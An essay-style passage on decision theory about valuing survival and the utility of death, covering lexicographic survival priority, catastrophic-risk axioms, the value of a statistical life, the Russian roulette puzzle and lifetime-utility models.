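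It is hard to show that a discontinuous ranking is irrational. In *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility*, Hammond concedes that the reasons for requiring continuity of a single agent are unclear, beyond mathematical convenience and a sense that it is natural. The case for continuity is stronger in games with several players, because an equilibrium may not exist without it.

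The familiar objection to putting survival first is that people accept small risks of death, as in the example of crossing a street for $10. *How to value a person's life* states that under expected utility, a 1 in 10,000 risk of dying is 1/10,000 as bad as dying. The textbook chapter *Valuing Life* suggests that it might seem somewhat irrational to spend all one's future resources on preventing small risks. A survival-first agent would do this unless the spending endangered it in other ways.

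This agent may cross a road to buy medicine if going without the medicine is more dangerous, but it can't cross to see a film unless the outing makes it safer. In practice, two options almost never have exactly the same chance of survival, so quality of life would almost never affect its choices.

Treating differences in p below 0.001 as ties would soften the rule, but the softened rule would violate transitivity. Suppose an agent has five options, each with a chance of survival 0.0005 lower than the one before and a slightly better life. The agent prefers each option to the previous one, but it prefers the first to the last because their chances of survival differ by 0.002.

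### Infinitesimal chances of death

Hammond's paper develops a kind of priority that applies to probabilities instead of outcomes. His earlier theorem excluded branches with zero probability, which is a problem in games because a player has to plan for moves that her opponent is supposed never to make.

He solves this by replacing zero with an infinitesimal ε, a positive number so small that adding it to itself any finite number of times never reaches 1. Probabilities can then be ordinary numbers, infinitesimals, or ratios built from both. He keeps the conditions on behaviour in trees and adds a refinement condition, under which infinitesimal probabilities may break a tie but not reverse a strict preference that the ordinary probabilities determine. He also requires continuity, but only for trees with ordinary probabilities.

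The agent must then maximise the expected value of a single ordinary utility function, ranking expected utilities in lexicographic order. To compare two expected utilities, it first compares their ordinary parts. If those are equal, it compares the terms in ε, then those in ε², and so on.

Suppose death has utility 0, and compare three prospects:

| Prospect | Expected utility |
| --- | --- |
| A life worth 10 for certain | 10 |
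| A life worth 10, with an ε chance of death instead | 10 − 10ε |
| A life worth 10.001, with an ε chance of death instead | 10.001 − 10.001ε |

The agent prefers the certain life to the second prospect, so it doesn't ignore the infinitesimal risk. But it prefers the third prospect to both, because any ordinary improvement outweighs an infinitesimal chance of death. A survival-first agent would rank the third prospect below the first.

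We can represent survival-first preferences in a similar way by making death infinitely bad instead of giving it an infinitesimal probability. Let u(d) = −1/ε. The value of a prospect is then pm − (1 − p)/ε. Whenever p is below 1, the second term is infinitely larger in magnitude than the first, so the agent compares chances of death first and uses m only when they are equal.

### Axioms for catastrophic risks

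Graciela Chichilnisky also rejects continuity in its usual form, but she doesn't give survival absolute priority. Her paper *Catastrophical risk* (2002) starts from a property she calls insensitivity to small-probability events. A ranking of lotteries is insensitive if, whenever an agent prefers lottery f to lottery g, there is some probability ε, here an ordinary number, such that any change to the outcomes on events less probable than ε leaves the preference unchanged.

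Expected utility has this property if utilities are bounded. Let δ be the amount by which the expected utility of f exceeds that of g, and let K be the largest absolute value a utility can have. Changing the outcomes on an event with probability below δ/(6K) changes each expected utility by less than δ/3, so f still has the higher expected utility.

The name "insensitive" is misleading. The value of ε depends on the pair of options, so an expected utility maximiser can still respond to a one-in-a-billion risk when two options are otherwise close. The property requires only that, for each pair, a small enough risk doesn't change the ranking. Chanel and Chichilnisky (2011), in *Valuing life*, state that the property is equivalent to a continuity condition used by Kenneth Arrow.

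Chichilnisky proposes three axioms:

1. The ranking is linear and continuous in utilities, where two lotteries count as close only if their utilities are close in almost every state.
2. The ranking is not insensitive to small-probability events.
3. The ranking is not insensitive to large-probability events, so rare events can't determine everything.

She proves that the agent must then maximise

λ · (expected utility) + (1 − λ) · Φ,

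where λ is strictly between 0 and 1, and Φ depends only on what happens in events of arbitrarily small probability. When the number of choices is finite, Chanel and Chichilnisky compare the rule to a mixture of expected utility and maximin, which judges an option by its worst possible outcome.

The maximin version resembles the bonus that Ana, Ben and Carla give to certain survival. Any chance of death, however small, lowers an option's score by the same amount. An agent that scores options this way therefore violates independence and has to give up one of the conditions that Ana, Ben and Carla give up.

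### One pill in a billion

Chichilnisky's evidence comes from a survey that Olivier Chanel emailed to the members of a French research centre in quantitative economics in February 1998. He asked them to imagine a billion identical pills, one of them lethal, and to say whether they would swallow one for a hypothetical payment of a million francs. Chanel and Chichilnisky convert this to $220,000, but at the 1998 exchange rate they quote, it was closer to $170,000.

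| Survey | Would take the pill | Would refuse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1998 (64 people) | 31 | 33 |
| 2009 (120 people) | 43 | 77 |

The 2009 survey included 57 people from the first one. Of these, 12 had switched from yes to no and 3 from no to yes. Nine of the 15 had become parents or had more children in the meantime. One person who switched to yes said they took much bigger risks in everyday life for no such reward.

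If the value of money and the badness of a risk are both proportional to their size, a person who refuses must value their life at more than €152 trillion, about seven times the world's annual income at the time. At $5.5 million per life, a figure the US Environmental Protection Agency has used, avoiding the risk from the pill would be worth about half a cent.

But this calculation assumes that each extra dollar is equally valuable, which expected utility doesn't require. In *Risk aversion and Catastrophic risks*, Blasco and Chichilnisky (2018) treat a life as an amount of wealth and try the utility function −e^(−γx), where a larger γ means more aversion to risk. With some values of γ, somebody whose life is worth between $1.7 million and $7 million is indifferent to the offer, and would refuse it if they were slightly more averse to risk. With a similar γ, a coin toss between $100 and $200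 is worth $149.98, two cents less than its expected value, so this person needn't be timid about small bets.

Expected utility can't explain someone who would refuse the same payment at every positive probability of death. Blasco and Chichilnisky say that some respondents would do this, but the survey couldn't have shown it because it asked about only one probability and one sum of money. To test for discontinuity, Chanel would have had to repeat the question with a trillion pills, then a quadrillion, and see who still refused.

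Their own formula illustrates what such people might be doing. If a life is worth $3 million and the payment is $220,000, the score of the offer approaches

λ × $3,000,000 + $220,000

as the chance of death approaches zero. Refusing scores $3,000,000. With λ = 0.95, the possibility of death costs a fixed $150,000, so the person accepts once the risk is small enough. With λ = 0.9 it costs $300,000, and they refuse however small the risk is. The dividing line is at about 0.927.

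Several people who refused said the payment was too small, and one said they would have accepted if they were almost destitute. These remarks fit both expected utility and Chichilnisky's rule, but they don't fit a rule that always puts survival before other goods.

A survival-first agent should probably take the pill. It could spend some of the money on a safer car, and if this lowered its chance of a fatal crash by even one in a million, the gain would be 1,000 times the risk from the pill. Refusing would make sense for this agent only if it couldn't buy any safety with the money.

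Everyday risks also create a problem for the maximin version of Chichilnisky's rule. People who refuse the pill may still die in an accident that afternoon, so death is the worst possible outcome of both choices. The fixed penalty then applies to both, and expected utility decides between them. Her theorem permits a Φ that responds only to deaths from the pill, but a supporter would have to explain why those deaths deserve extra weight when accidental deaths don't.

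A simpler explanation is that many refusers pictured the poison and paid little attention to the probability. Chanel and Chichilnisky consider this plausible even though 84 per cent of the 1998 group had taken or taught graduate courses in statistics. It would explain why people who refuse the pill still accept the risk of dying in a car. The survey is good evidence that numerate people's answers are hard to reconcile with the usual monetary values of life, but weak evidence that their preferences are discontinuous.

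### Does irreversible failure require priority for survival?

Kirk (2026), in *Continuation—Performance Decomposition in Dynamic Games with Irreversible Failure*, tries to derive the priority of survival without assuming that agents care most about it. He considers games that end permanently when a player fails, for example by going bankrupt. Calculating a strategy's expected utility in such a game requires assigning payoffs to what happens after failure. Kirk regards these payoffs as arbitrary because the structure of the game doesn't determine them.

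He proposes comparing strategies first by their "continuation profile", the list of probabilities of surviving past period 1, period 2 and so on. An earlier entry takes priority over all later ones. If two profiles are identical, "performance" breaks the tie. This is the expected payoff given that failure never happens. He claims that the priority follows from three conditions:

- Failure-completion invariance: the ranking doesn't depend on the payoffs that a modeller assigns after failure.
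- Survival locality: two strategies with a positive chance of never failing are equally good if, given that they never fail, they produce the same histories with the same probabilities.
- Local expected-utility coherence: among strategies with the same continuation profile and a positive chance of never failing, the ranking follows performance.

Survival locality, as written, conflicts with Kirk's conclusion. Suppose an agent chooses at random between a safe path and a step off a cliff. One strategy takes the safe path with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1. Given survival, the agent took the safe path in both cases, so the histories are the same and survival locality requires the two strategies to be equally good. But Kirk's rule ranks the first higher. The survivors-only rule, which he doesn't want, satisfies all three conditions.

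His theorem doesn't exclude that rule either. In the theorem, some measure of survival comes first in the ranking, but this measure could give every strategy the same score, in which case only performance matters.

The proof sketch suggests that Kirk meant survival locality to apply only to strategies with the same chances of survival. This removes the conflict, but the conclusion still doesn't follow. Score each strategy by

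(probability of never failing) × e^(performance).

This score uses no payoffs after failure, and it follows performance when the chances of survival are equal, so it satisfies the repaired conditions. But it lets better performance make up for a lower chance of survival. A 0.9 chance of survival with performance 1 scores about 2.45, higher than certain survival with performance 0.5, which scores about 1.65. The score has the form p · h(m), the family of rules we derived earlier for agents who ignore the hazards they have survived.

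Two further results in the paper concern rules that give each strategy a single number. Both assume the priority for survival that they are meant to support. The first requires a strategy with a better continuation profile to get a higher number. The second assumes that even tiny improvements in survival eventually outweigh any difference in performance. Kirk acknowledges that coherent alternatives exist for anyone who drops one of his assumptions.

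He is right that the structure of a game doesn't determine the utility of death, but in his definitions it doesn't determine the payoffs in life either, so he adds those separately. An agent's preferences can supply both, for instance through answers to the standard gamble.

The continuation profile is also a strange measure of survival. Suppose an operation carries a 1 per cent risk of death now and removes all danger afterwards. Without it, the patient survives the first period with probability 0.991 and the second with probability 0.5, and is then safe. The chance of surviving both periods is 0.99 with the operation and about 0.496 without it. Kirk's rule still rejects the operation, because it gives priority to the first period, in which the chance of survival is 0.991 without the operation and 0.99 with it.

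This example also contradicts his claim that the rule is the limit of penalising failure more and more heavily. His penalty is proportional to a weighted sum of the chances of having failed by each date, with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. That sum is 0.01 with the operation and about 0.257 without it, so the operation is better when the penalty is large enough.

For a patient who is certain to die eventually, the probability of never failing is zero whatever she does. Kirk sets performance to minus infinity when that probability is zero, so the quality of her life can't break ties between her options. His bank-run example avoids this by using a fixed final date. A mortal agent could do the same, but its ranking would depend on the date it picked.

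## The utility of death and the price of survival

Given the utilities of outcomes in life, the utility of death, u(d), determines how much quality of life an expected-utility maximiser would give up for a better chance of survival.

### How u(d) settles a choice

Suppose option A gives a 0.9 chance of survival and an average utility of 10 given survival, while option B gives a 0.99 chance and an average utility of 8. A is better if

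0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × u(d) > 0.99 × 8 + 0.01 × u(d).

This simplifies to 1.08 + 0.09u(d) > 0, so A is better exactly when u(d) is above −12. If u(d) = 0, A is worth 9 and B is worth 7.92. If u(d) = −20, A is worth 7 and B is worth 7.72.

Since the zero of the scale is a convention, what matters is how far each life lies above death. When u(d) = −12, life under A is 22 units better than death and life under B is 20 units better. The first gap is 10 per cent larger than the second, B's chance of survival is 10 per cent higher than A's, and the two advantages cancel. If both lives are better than death, A is better whenever

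[m_A − u(d)] / [m_B − u(d)] > p_B / p_A.

As u(d) falls, the left side approaches 1, because the difference in utility between the two lives becomes small compared with the difference between either life and death. An agent with a very low u(d) therefore behaves almost like a survival-first agent, but it still accepts a small enough risk of death for a better life.

The standard gamble can supply the missing number. Let r be the agent's answer when the certain life is worth 8 and the gamble offers a life worth 10 or death. Under expected utility,

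8 = 10r + (1 − r)u(d), so u(d) = (8 − 10r) / (1 − r).

An answer of 0.90 implies that u(d) = −10, so the agent should choose A. An answer of 0.95 implies that u(d) = −30, so it should choose B. An answer of 0.99 implies that u(d) = −190. Probably few people can tell whether they would accept a 10 per cent risk of death for such an improvement or only a 5 per cent risk, so even honest answers may leave u(d) very uncertain.

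### Adding a constant to life

Only the difference in utility between life and death matters, so lowering the utility of death, u(d), has the same effect as raising the utility of every life by a constant. This can change an agent's choices only if the agent can affect its own survival.

Economists often study saving with an additive model, in which the value of a life is a weighted sum of the utilities of its periods. Bommier, Harenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Recursive Preferences, the Value of Life, and Household Finance*, write it as

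V_t = (1 − β)u(c_t) + β[π_t E(V_{t+1}) + (1 − π_t)u(d)].

Here V_t is the value of the future to an agent alive at time t, c_t is what it consumes, π_t is its probability of surviving to the next period, and β is the weight on the future, between 0 and 1.

Now add a constant k to u(c) in every period of life and leave u(d) unchanged. If we substitute the equation into itself period after period, we find that the value at the start rises by

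k(1 − β)(1 + βS₁ + β²S₂ + …),

where S_t is the probability of still being alive at time t. If the agent can't influence these probabilities, every plan gains the same amount and the ranking stays as it was. Otherwise the plans with better survival gain more.

Suppose an agent lives for at most two periods, with β = 1/2 and u(d) = 0. The value of a plan is then 0.5u(c₀) + 0.25πu(c₁). The agent can spend its money, save it, or save and also buy a treatment that improves its chance of reaching the second period.

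| Plan | Utility now | Utility later, if alive | π | Value | Value after adding 20 to life |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spend | 6 | 2 | 0.8 | 3.4 | 17.4 |
| Save | 4 | 8 | 0.8 | 3.6 | 17.6 |
| Save and buy the treatment | 3 | 8 | 0.9 | 3.3 | 17.8 |

The constant adds 14 to the first two plans, so saving still beats spending by 0.2. It adds 14.5 to the third, which moves from last place to first.

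*Value of Life and Annuity Demand* (Pashchenko and Porapakkarm, 2020) explains that in the additive model, a constant utility of being alive doesn't alter saving because it doesn't change the benefit of an extra dollar. Once agents can affect their mortality, economists have to include this constant, since otherwise the agents in their models may try to die sooner. Likewise, a constant extra reward for every step an artificial agent keeps running can change its behavior if its actions can affect when it stops.

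Under the common utility function u(c) = k − 1/c, with the utility of death u(d) set to 0, the constant k determines which levels of consumption make life worse than death. If k = 0, every level of consumption has negative utility, so every life is worse than death. A study of saving that takes the risk of death as given would never reveal this problem. If k = 0.1, life is worse than death only when consumption is below 10. Bommier and colleagues point out that an agent this poor would have a reason to play Russian roulette. They trace the problem not to the additive form but to the assumption that the agent is equally reluctant, at every level of consumption, to let consumption vary over time. They suggest that the agent could be less reluctant when consumption is very low. In models that aren't additive, the utility of death can affect saving as well.

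### The value of a statistical life

The value of a statistical life is the rate at which a person gives up wealth for a small reduction in the probability of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their own risk by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $1 million to prevent one death on average, so the value is $1 million. Governments use such figures to judge safety rules. *Risk, Death, and Well-Being* (Adler 2025) cites the US Office of Management and Budget as saying that the largest benefits of major federal regulations come from those that reduce the risk of death.

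In the standard model, which Hammitt and Treich (2007), in *Statistical vs. Identified Lives in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, describe, a person with wealth w has expected utility

p · u(w) + (1 − p) · v(w),

where v(w) is the utility of dying and leaving w behind. This replaces the single number u(d) with a function of the bequest. A small change dp in the chance of survival and a small change dw in wealth alter expected utility by

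[u(w) − v(w)] dp + [p · u′(w) + (1 − p) · v′(w)] dw,

where u′(w) and v′(w) are the utilities of an extra dollar in life and at death. Setting the total change to zero and solving for −dw/dp gives

VSL = [u(w) − v(w)] / [p · u′(w) + (1 − p) · v′(w)].

The numerator is how much better it is to live than to die with the same wealth. The denominator is the expected utility of an extra dollar when the person doesn't yet know whether they will live.

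In an example from *Life and Death Choices*, u(w) = √w, v(w) = √w − 3,162, and wealth is $25,000. The numerator, u(w) − v(w), is 3,162. An extra dollar adds about 0.00316 to utility whether the person lives or dies, so the value of a statistical life is about $1 million whatever their chance of survival. To accept certain death, however, they would need about $11 million more to leave to their heirs, not $1 million.

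Most people probably care more about money they can spend themselves. Pratt and Zeckhauser (1996), in *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth*, use the functions u(w) = 10 + 5 ln w and v(w) = ln w, with wealth of 50. An extra unit of money is then worth five times as much in life as at death. The numerator is about 25.6, and the value of a statistical life depends on the chance of survival:

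| Chance of survival | Expected utility of an extra unit of money | Value of a statistical life |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 0.0992 | 259 |
| 0.75 | 0.08 | 321 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 427 |
| 0.1 | 0.028 | 916 |

Pratt and Zeckhauser call this the "dead-anyway" effect. A person in great danger will probably lose the use of their money whatever they do, so they give up less by spending it on safety. If utility is u(w) = w for the living and zero for the dead, whatever their wealth, the formula reduces to w/p, which grows without limit as p approaches zero. The effect reverses for a parent whose family depends on their wages, if an extra dollar would be worth more to the family after the parent's death than before.

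The formula applies only to small changes in risk. In the same example, someone with a 0.75 chance of survival would pay 15.7 to raise it to 0.8125. Multiplying the value of a statistical life by the change in risk gives 20. The person would pay less than that because each payment leaves them poorer and makes the next one harder to afford. Pratt and Zeckhauser call this the "high-payment" effect.

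The two effects pull in opposite directions when the same expected number of deaths falls on fewer people. With their functions, we can compare one person facing certain death with 100 people who each face a 1 per cent risk:

| Share of the risk removed | Paid by the one person | Paid by the 100 people together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One quarter | 48.0 | 64.1 |
| One tenth | 42.0 | 25.8 |

In the first row, the one person has almost nothing left to offer. In the second row, the dead-anyway effect is stronger. Pratt and Zeckhauser argue that a government shouldn't copy this effect when it spends public money. A dying patient may have little further use for their own savings, but the taxes that pay for treatment come from people who would otherwise use the money.

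Compensation also depends on how much people know about their own risk. Hammitt and Treich analyse a paradox due to John Broome. Consider two people who each have wealth of 100 and a 0.9 chance of survival, and for whom money is worthless after death. A project that lowers each person's chance by 0.1 would be acceptable to each for a payment of 12.5, because 0.8 × 112.5 = 90. If they learn that one of them bears all the extra risk, that person's chance falls by 0.2 and he or she needs 28.6, while the other needs nothing, so the average is 14.3. A project that pays each of them 13 therefore passes a cost-benefit test before they learn this and fails it afterwards, although the expected number of deaths is the same. Their average expected utility with the project is 90.4 in both cases, compared with 90 without it. The paradox therefore comes from adding up money that is worth different amounts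 to different people.

Economists can also run the calculation backwards. If money is worthless to the dead, v(w) is the constant u(d), and

u(d) = u(w) − VSL · p · u′(w).

Someone with wealth w of $90,000, utility √w, almost no immediate risk of death and a value of a statistical life of $6 million would have a utility of death, u(d), of about −9,700. Bommier and colleagues calibrate their model to estimates of the value of a statistical life, so they use what people pay for safety to measure how bad people consider death.

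### Russian roulette

A puzzle attributed to Richard Zeckhauser turns the dead-anyway effect into a test of expected utility. A captive has to play Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver, and his captors offer to sell him some of the bullets. He has wealth of 100, values money in proportion to its amount, and has no use for it after death. His expected utility is his chance of survival times his remaining wealth. If a purchase raises his chance of survival from p to q, the most he would pay is the y that satisfies

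100p = q(100 − y), so y = 100(1 − p/q).

| Bullets in the gun | Bullets removed | Chance of survival before | Chance of survival after | Most he would pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 5/6 | 1 | 16.7 |
| 2 | 2 | 2/3 | 1 | 33.3 |
| 4 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 33.3 |
| 5 | 1 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 50.0 |

So he should pay twice as much to remove one of four bullets as to remove the only bullet. Pratt and Zeckhauser, referring to Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, note that most people have the opposite intuition. *Another Rationality Test* (2011), by the economist Steven Landsburg on The Big Questions, instead compares removing one of four bullets with removing both of two. Almost everybody would pay more to remove the two, and Landsburg admits that he would have too.

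His argument for equal payments goes through four games:

1. A six-chamber gun holds two bullets, and the captive can remove both.
2. A three-chamber gun holds one bullet, and he can remove it.
3. The captors toss a coin. On heads they execute him, and on tails he plays the second game.
4. A six-chamber gun holds four bullets, and he can remove one.

The first two games both let him replace a one-in-three risk of death with none. The third only adds to the second a chance that he dies whatever he does, and he has no use for money if that happens. The fourth has the same probabilities as the third, because three of the bullets can't be removed and they kill him half the time. He should therefore pay the same amount in all four.

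Separability given survival justifies the step from the second game to the third if "survival" means surviving the coin toss. The captive has a one-half chance of surviving the toss whether or not he pays, so he should rank the two options as he would if he were sure to survive it. On this definition, the outcomes given survival must include being killed later by the remaining bullet.

If "survival" means living through the whole game, separability isn't enough to give the roulette result. The earlier agent that scores a prospect by its chance of survival plus its average utility satisfies separability. But if utility is wealth divided by 100, that agent pays 33.3 to remove both of two bullets and only 16.7 to remove one of four. The roulette result requires that multiplying two prospects' chances of survival by the same factor never changes how the agent ranks them, which is the condition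 we derived earlier for agents who ignore the hazards they have survived.

Linear utility, however, isn't needed. Any agent that maximises expected utility, prefers life to death and wants more money while alive values removing both of two bullets the same as removing one of four, and values removing the only bullet less.

The intuitive answer may be right for a slightly different question. Suppose money matters as much after death as before it, so that wealth w has utility w in life and w − 100 at death. An expected utility maximiser with these preferences would pay up to 100 times the reduction in the probability of death, which is 33.3 to remove both of two bullets, 16.7 to remove one of four and 16.7 to remove the only one. The puzzle's stipulation that the captive has no heirs he cares about rules out such preferences. People who care what happens to their families may find this hard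 to imagine. One of Landsburg's readers added that even someone without heirs might mind how much money the captors get.

Another explanation is that the captive places a special value on certain survival. If he adds a bonus of 10 when he is sure to live, he pays 43.3 to remove both bullets from a gun that holds two, compared with 33.3 to remove one of four. But he pays only 26.7 to remove the bullet from a gun that holds one. The bonus has to exceed 16.7 for him to pay more for this than for removing one of four. The objections we considered for Ana, Ben and Carla also apply to such a bonus.

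*Zeckhauser's roulette*, a forum post, suggests that people anticipate blame. Someone who refuses to pay to remove both bullets and then dies could have saved himself for certain by paying, whereas with four bullets he risks death whether or not he pays. This is psychologically plausible, but a dead captive can't regret anything, so regret could matter only if he imagines it beforehand.

These explanations make the common answer easier to understand, but with outcomes this simple, only caring about money after death makes it consistent with expected utility. An experiment could test that explanation by telling people that the captors will take all the money of anyone who dies. If people still offered more to remove both of two bullets, concern for heirs couldn't be the reason.

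### Separating beliefs from utilities

So far we have assumed that everyone knows the chance of survival. When an observer has to infer both a person's beliefs and their utilities from bets, the two become hard to separate. Eva and Felix can each bet on whether they will be alive in a year, with winnings going to their heirs if they die:

| | Eva | Felix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Believed chance of survival | 0.9 | 0.75 |
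| Utility of a dollar if alive | 1 | 1.2 |
| Utility of a dollar if dead | 1 | 0.4 |
| Believed chance × utility, if alive | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Believed chance × utility, if dead | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Both are indifferent between $1 if they live and $9 if they die, and they make the same choice between any other two bets of this kind. Yet Felix thinks he is two and a half times as likely to die as Eva thinks she is. Their bets let us work out only the products in the last two rows. We could get Felix's beliefs wrong by assuming that a dollar is worth the same to him whether he lives or dies, just as an observer could misread the husband in Aumann's letter to Savage.

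We can't infer how bad death is for Eva from her bets, either. Adding 1,000 to all of her utilities in life would leave her bets unchanged, because a bet on survival doesn't change the probability of survival. The same constant made no difference to saving in the additive model. If money were worthless to Eva after death, she would offer any sum payable at her death in return for a cent payable if she lived, and we could infer nothing about her beliefs from her bets except that she thought survival possible.

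A hypothetical comparison with known odds can separate a person's probability of survival from the value they place on money at death. Eva and Felix each imagine that a fair coin determines whether they live or die, and say how much money at death would be as good as $1 in life. Eva says $1 and Felix says $3. Felix's actual bets treat $1 in life as equal to $9 at death, which is three times his answer for the fair coin, so he must think survival is three times as likely as death, a probability of 0.75. Eva makes the same bets, so she must think survival is nine times as likely as death, a probability of 0.9.

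*An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) formalises this method as a theorem. It assumes two rankings, one of ordinary acts, whose results depend on which state of the world occurs, and one of lotteries over pairs of a state and a prize. Both rankings satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and they agree about prizes within any single state. These conditions hold exactly when the person's choices maximise expected utility with subjective probabilities and utilities that may differ between states.

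The drawback is that we cannot observe the second ranking in ordinary betting. Felix has to imagine that his survival depends on a coin toss, although he thinks his real chance is much better than even. His answer is useful only if he can set aside his actual beliefs when giving it.

Choices that change the chance of survival provide some of the missing information, but they have a similar problem. Suppose a worker demands an extra $500 to accept a job that, according to official figures, adds a 1 in 10,000 risk of death. If he believes the figures, his value of a statistical life is $5 million. If he thinks the added risk is twice as high, it is $2.5 million. The extra $500 equals the added risk he believes he faces multiplied by what survival is worth to him. To separate the two, we need either a risk whose stated size he believes or an independent measure of his belief.

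The beliefs and utilities of people who don't maximise expected utility may be easier to infer from their behaviour. Mononen shows in *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity* that, for many models of choice with unknown probabilities, behaviour often determines both uniquely. This result doesn't help with Eva and Felix, because both maximise expected utility.

### Is there anyone for whom death has a utility?

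Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us, because we never exist while it is present. If he was right, u(d) seems to be a utility that nobody ever has.

The objection may be that u(d) should be zero because the dead feel neither pleasure nor pain. But we choose where to put zero on a utility scale, so the absence of feeling doesn't determine a number. We could put zero at a life that contains no pleasure and no pain. Setting u(d) = 0 would then mean that the agent is indifferent between such a life and death, which a living person may or may not be. It still wouldn't make the agent indifferent to dying. If life is worth 10 and death is worth 0, the agent gains from every increase in p.

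Even a stricter Epicurean, who claims to be indifferent between dying and living, can't be indifferent between death and every possible life if she cares how her life goes. If death is as good as a life worth 8 and also as good as a life worth 10, transitivity makes the two lives equally good. She could avoid this by refusing to compare death with life, which leaves u(d) undefined. But then her preferences violate completeness, and they don't determine whether she should choose A or B, or whether she should look before crossing a road.

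The game theorist Ken Binmore's solution to the roulette puzzle gives death a utility without assuming that being dead is like anything. He says he first gave the common answer, then changed his mind when he learned that it was inconsistent with preferring life to death and more money to less. The standard calculation assigns utility 0 to death and 1 to being alive without having paid. Let x be the most he would pay to remove both of two bullets. Then being alive and poorer by x must have utility 2/3, which was his chance of survival before paying. Let y be the most he would pay to remove one of four bullets. Half the utility of being alive and poorer by y must equal 1/3, his chance of survival with four bullets, so that utility is also 2/3. Since he prefers more money to less, x and y are equal. The 0 and the 1 represent only his preference for life over death, and any other pair of numbers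 in the same order would lead to the same payments.

An Epicurean can accept the calculation and still ask why anyone should have this preference. *Life and Death Choices* describes u(d) as a living person's evaluation for planning, which explains whose utility it is but doesn't justify its value. Deprivationists try to justify it by arguing that death is bad for someone because of the good life it prevents, even if being dead is not bad in itself. Ben Bradley defends a view of this kind, which Adler compares with his own.

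Deprivation fits the formula well. An agent that dies loses m − u(d), the difference between the life it would have had and death. The loss is large for someone with good years ahead and negative for someone whose future would be worse than death. Both sides can also agree about fear, which was Epicurus's main concern. People experience fear of death while they are alive, so it affects how well their lives go. Someone who lost that fear completely could still have the same u(d) and pay for a safer car.

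## Whole lives, past experience and the length of life

So far, each prospect has had one chance of death and one distribution of outcomes for survivors. But people face some risk of death in every year they are alive. An outcome is then a whole life, which can vary in length and in what each year is like.

### A hazard at every age

Economists who study saving under an uncertain lifespan mostly use a model that goes back to Yaari (1965), in *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer*. Let u(c_t) be the utility of what the agent consumes in year t, and let β be the weight it gives to each year relative to the year before. A life that lasts T years has utility

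u(c₀) + βu(c₁) + … + β^(T−1)u(c_(T−1)).

The agent doesn't know T, so it maximises the expected value of this sum. Year t contributes to every life long enough to include it, so we can add up the terms year by year instead of life by life. This gives

Σ S_t · β^t · u(c_t),

where S_t is the probability of being alive in year t. The weight on a future year is therefore the product of a survival probability and a factor for time preference, as Drouhin (2019), in *Non-Stationary Additive Utility and Time Consistency*, points out. The additive model in the previous section has the same form if death has utility 0.

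Once the agent is 50, the terms for its first 50 years are the same in every plan it can still follow, so they can't affect how it ranks those plans. Its ranking of possible futures therefore doesn't depend on what it has already consumed or lived through, a property called history independence. Past spending can still affect its choices by limiting what it can afford.

An extra year also adds the same amount of utility however good the earlier years were. Bommier and Villeneuve (2008), in *Risk Aversion and the Value of Risk to Life*, compare this to valuing an extra dollar equally whether rich or poor, which makes a person indifferent to financial risk. They report that John Broome called the corresponding assumption about years of healthy life "surely implausible".

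An agent without time preference (β = 1), whose years all have utility 1, can either live 60 years for certain or accept an even chance of living 40 or 80 years. In the gamble it is sure of the first 40 years and has a one-half chance of each of the next 40, so the expected utility is 40 + 20 = 60. This is the same as living 60 years for certain, so the agent is indifferent.

### Aversion to risk about lifetime utility

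Bommier (2006), in *Uncertain Lifetime and Intertemporal Choice*, showed that the usual models assume this indifference, and proposed relaxing it. In the version in Bommier (2007), in *Mortality, Time Preference and Life-Cycle Models*, the agent has no time preference. It adds up the utilities of its years, applies an increasing function φ to the total, and maximises

E[φ(u(c₀) + u(c₁) + … + u(c_(T−1)))].

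If φ is concave, each extra unit of lifetime utility adds less value than the one before, so the agent dislikes risk about its lifetime utility. Let φ(x) = 1 − exp(−0.02x). Then 60 years for certain scores 0.699, while the gamble between 40 and 80 years scores 0.674. About 56 years for certain would also score 0.674, so the agent would give up nearly four years of life expectancy to avoid the gamble. Bommier and Villeneuve call this attitude mortality risk aversion. With this φ and a utility of 1 per year, its strength is 0.02 at every age.

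Ordinary discounting can produce the same number. If an agent in Yaari's model discounts continuously at 2 per cent a year, a life of T years with utility 1 per year is worth (1 − exp(−0.02T))/0.02. That is 50 times φ(T), so this agent also treats the gamble as equivalent to 56 years. Hammitt and Tunçel (2015) note in *Preferences for Life-Expectancy Gains* that, for years of constant quality, discounting future life and being averse to risk about its length are mathematically the same.

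To tell the two agents apart, we need a different question, which Bommier takes from Richard (1975). Suppose the length of life is certain, and each half of it has utility 30 if it goes well and 10 if it goes badly. In the first lottery, one half goes well and the other badly, and a coin toss determines which. In the second, the coin toss determines whether both halves go well or both go badly. Each half has an even chance of going well in either lottery, so an agent in Yaari's model is indifferent between them, whatever its discount rate. For an agent with the curved φ, the first lottery is equivalent to a certain lifetime utility of 40, and the second to only about 36.

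### When the past is part of the outcome

Let x be the lifetime utility an agent has accumulated so far, and Y the utility still to come. The agent knows x but not Y, and ranks its possible futures by

E[φ(x + Y)].

Greta and Hugo are both 50. Greta's years have been good, with a utility of 1 each, so she has x = 50. Hugo has been ill for much of his life and has x = 10. Each can either have ten more good years for certain or undergo an operation with equal chances of immediate death and 22 more good years. The table gives the scores without and with the operation for three choices of φ.

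| φ(x) | Greta, without / with | Hugo, without / with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x | 60 / 61 | 20 / 21 |
| √x | 7.746 / 7.778 | 4.472 / 4.410 |
| 1 − exp(−0.02x) | 0.6988 / 0.6976 | 0.3297 / 0.3270 |

Both choose the operation with the straight line and refuse it with the exponential. With the square root, Greta accepts and Hugo refuses, although they have the same options and the same φ. Hugo refuses because his whole life would have a utility of only 10 if the operation killed him, and the square root is steep at such low values.

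An agent that uses the square root still satisfies the outcome-only condition, because the final outcomes here are whole lives. "Fifty good years and then ten more" is a different life from Hugo's. The agent also satisfies independence, because it maximises the expected value of a single function of whole lives. Its past affects today's choice because the past is part of every outcome it can still reach.

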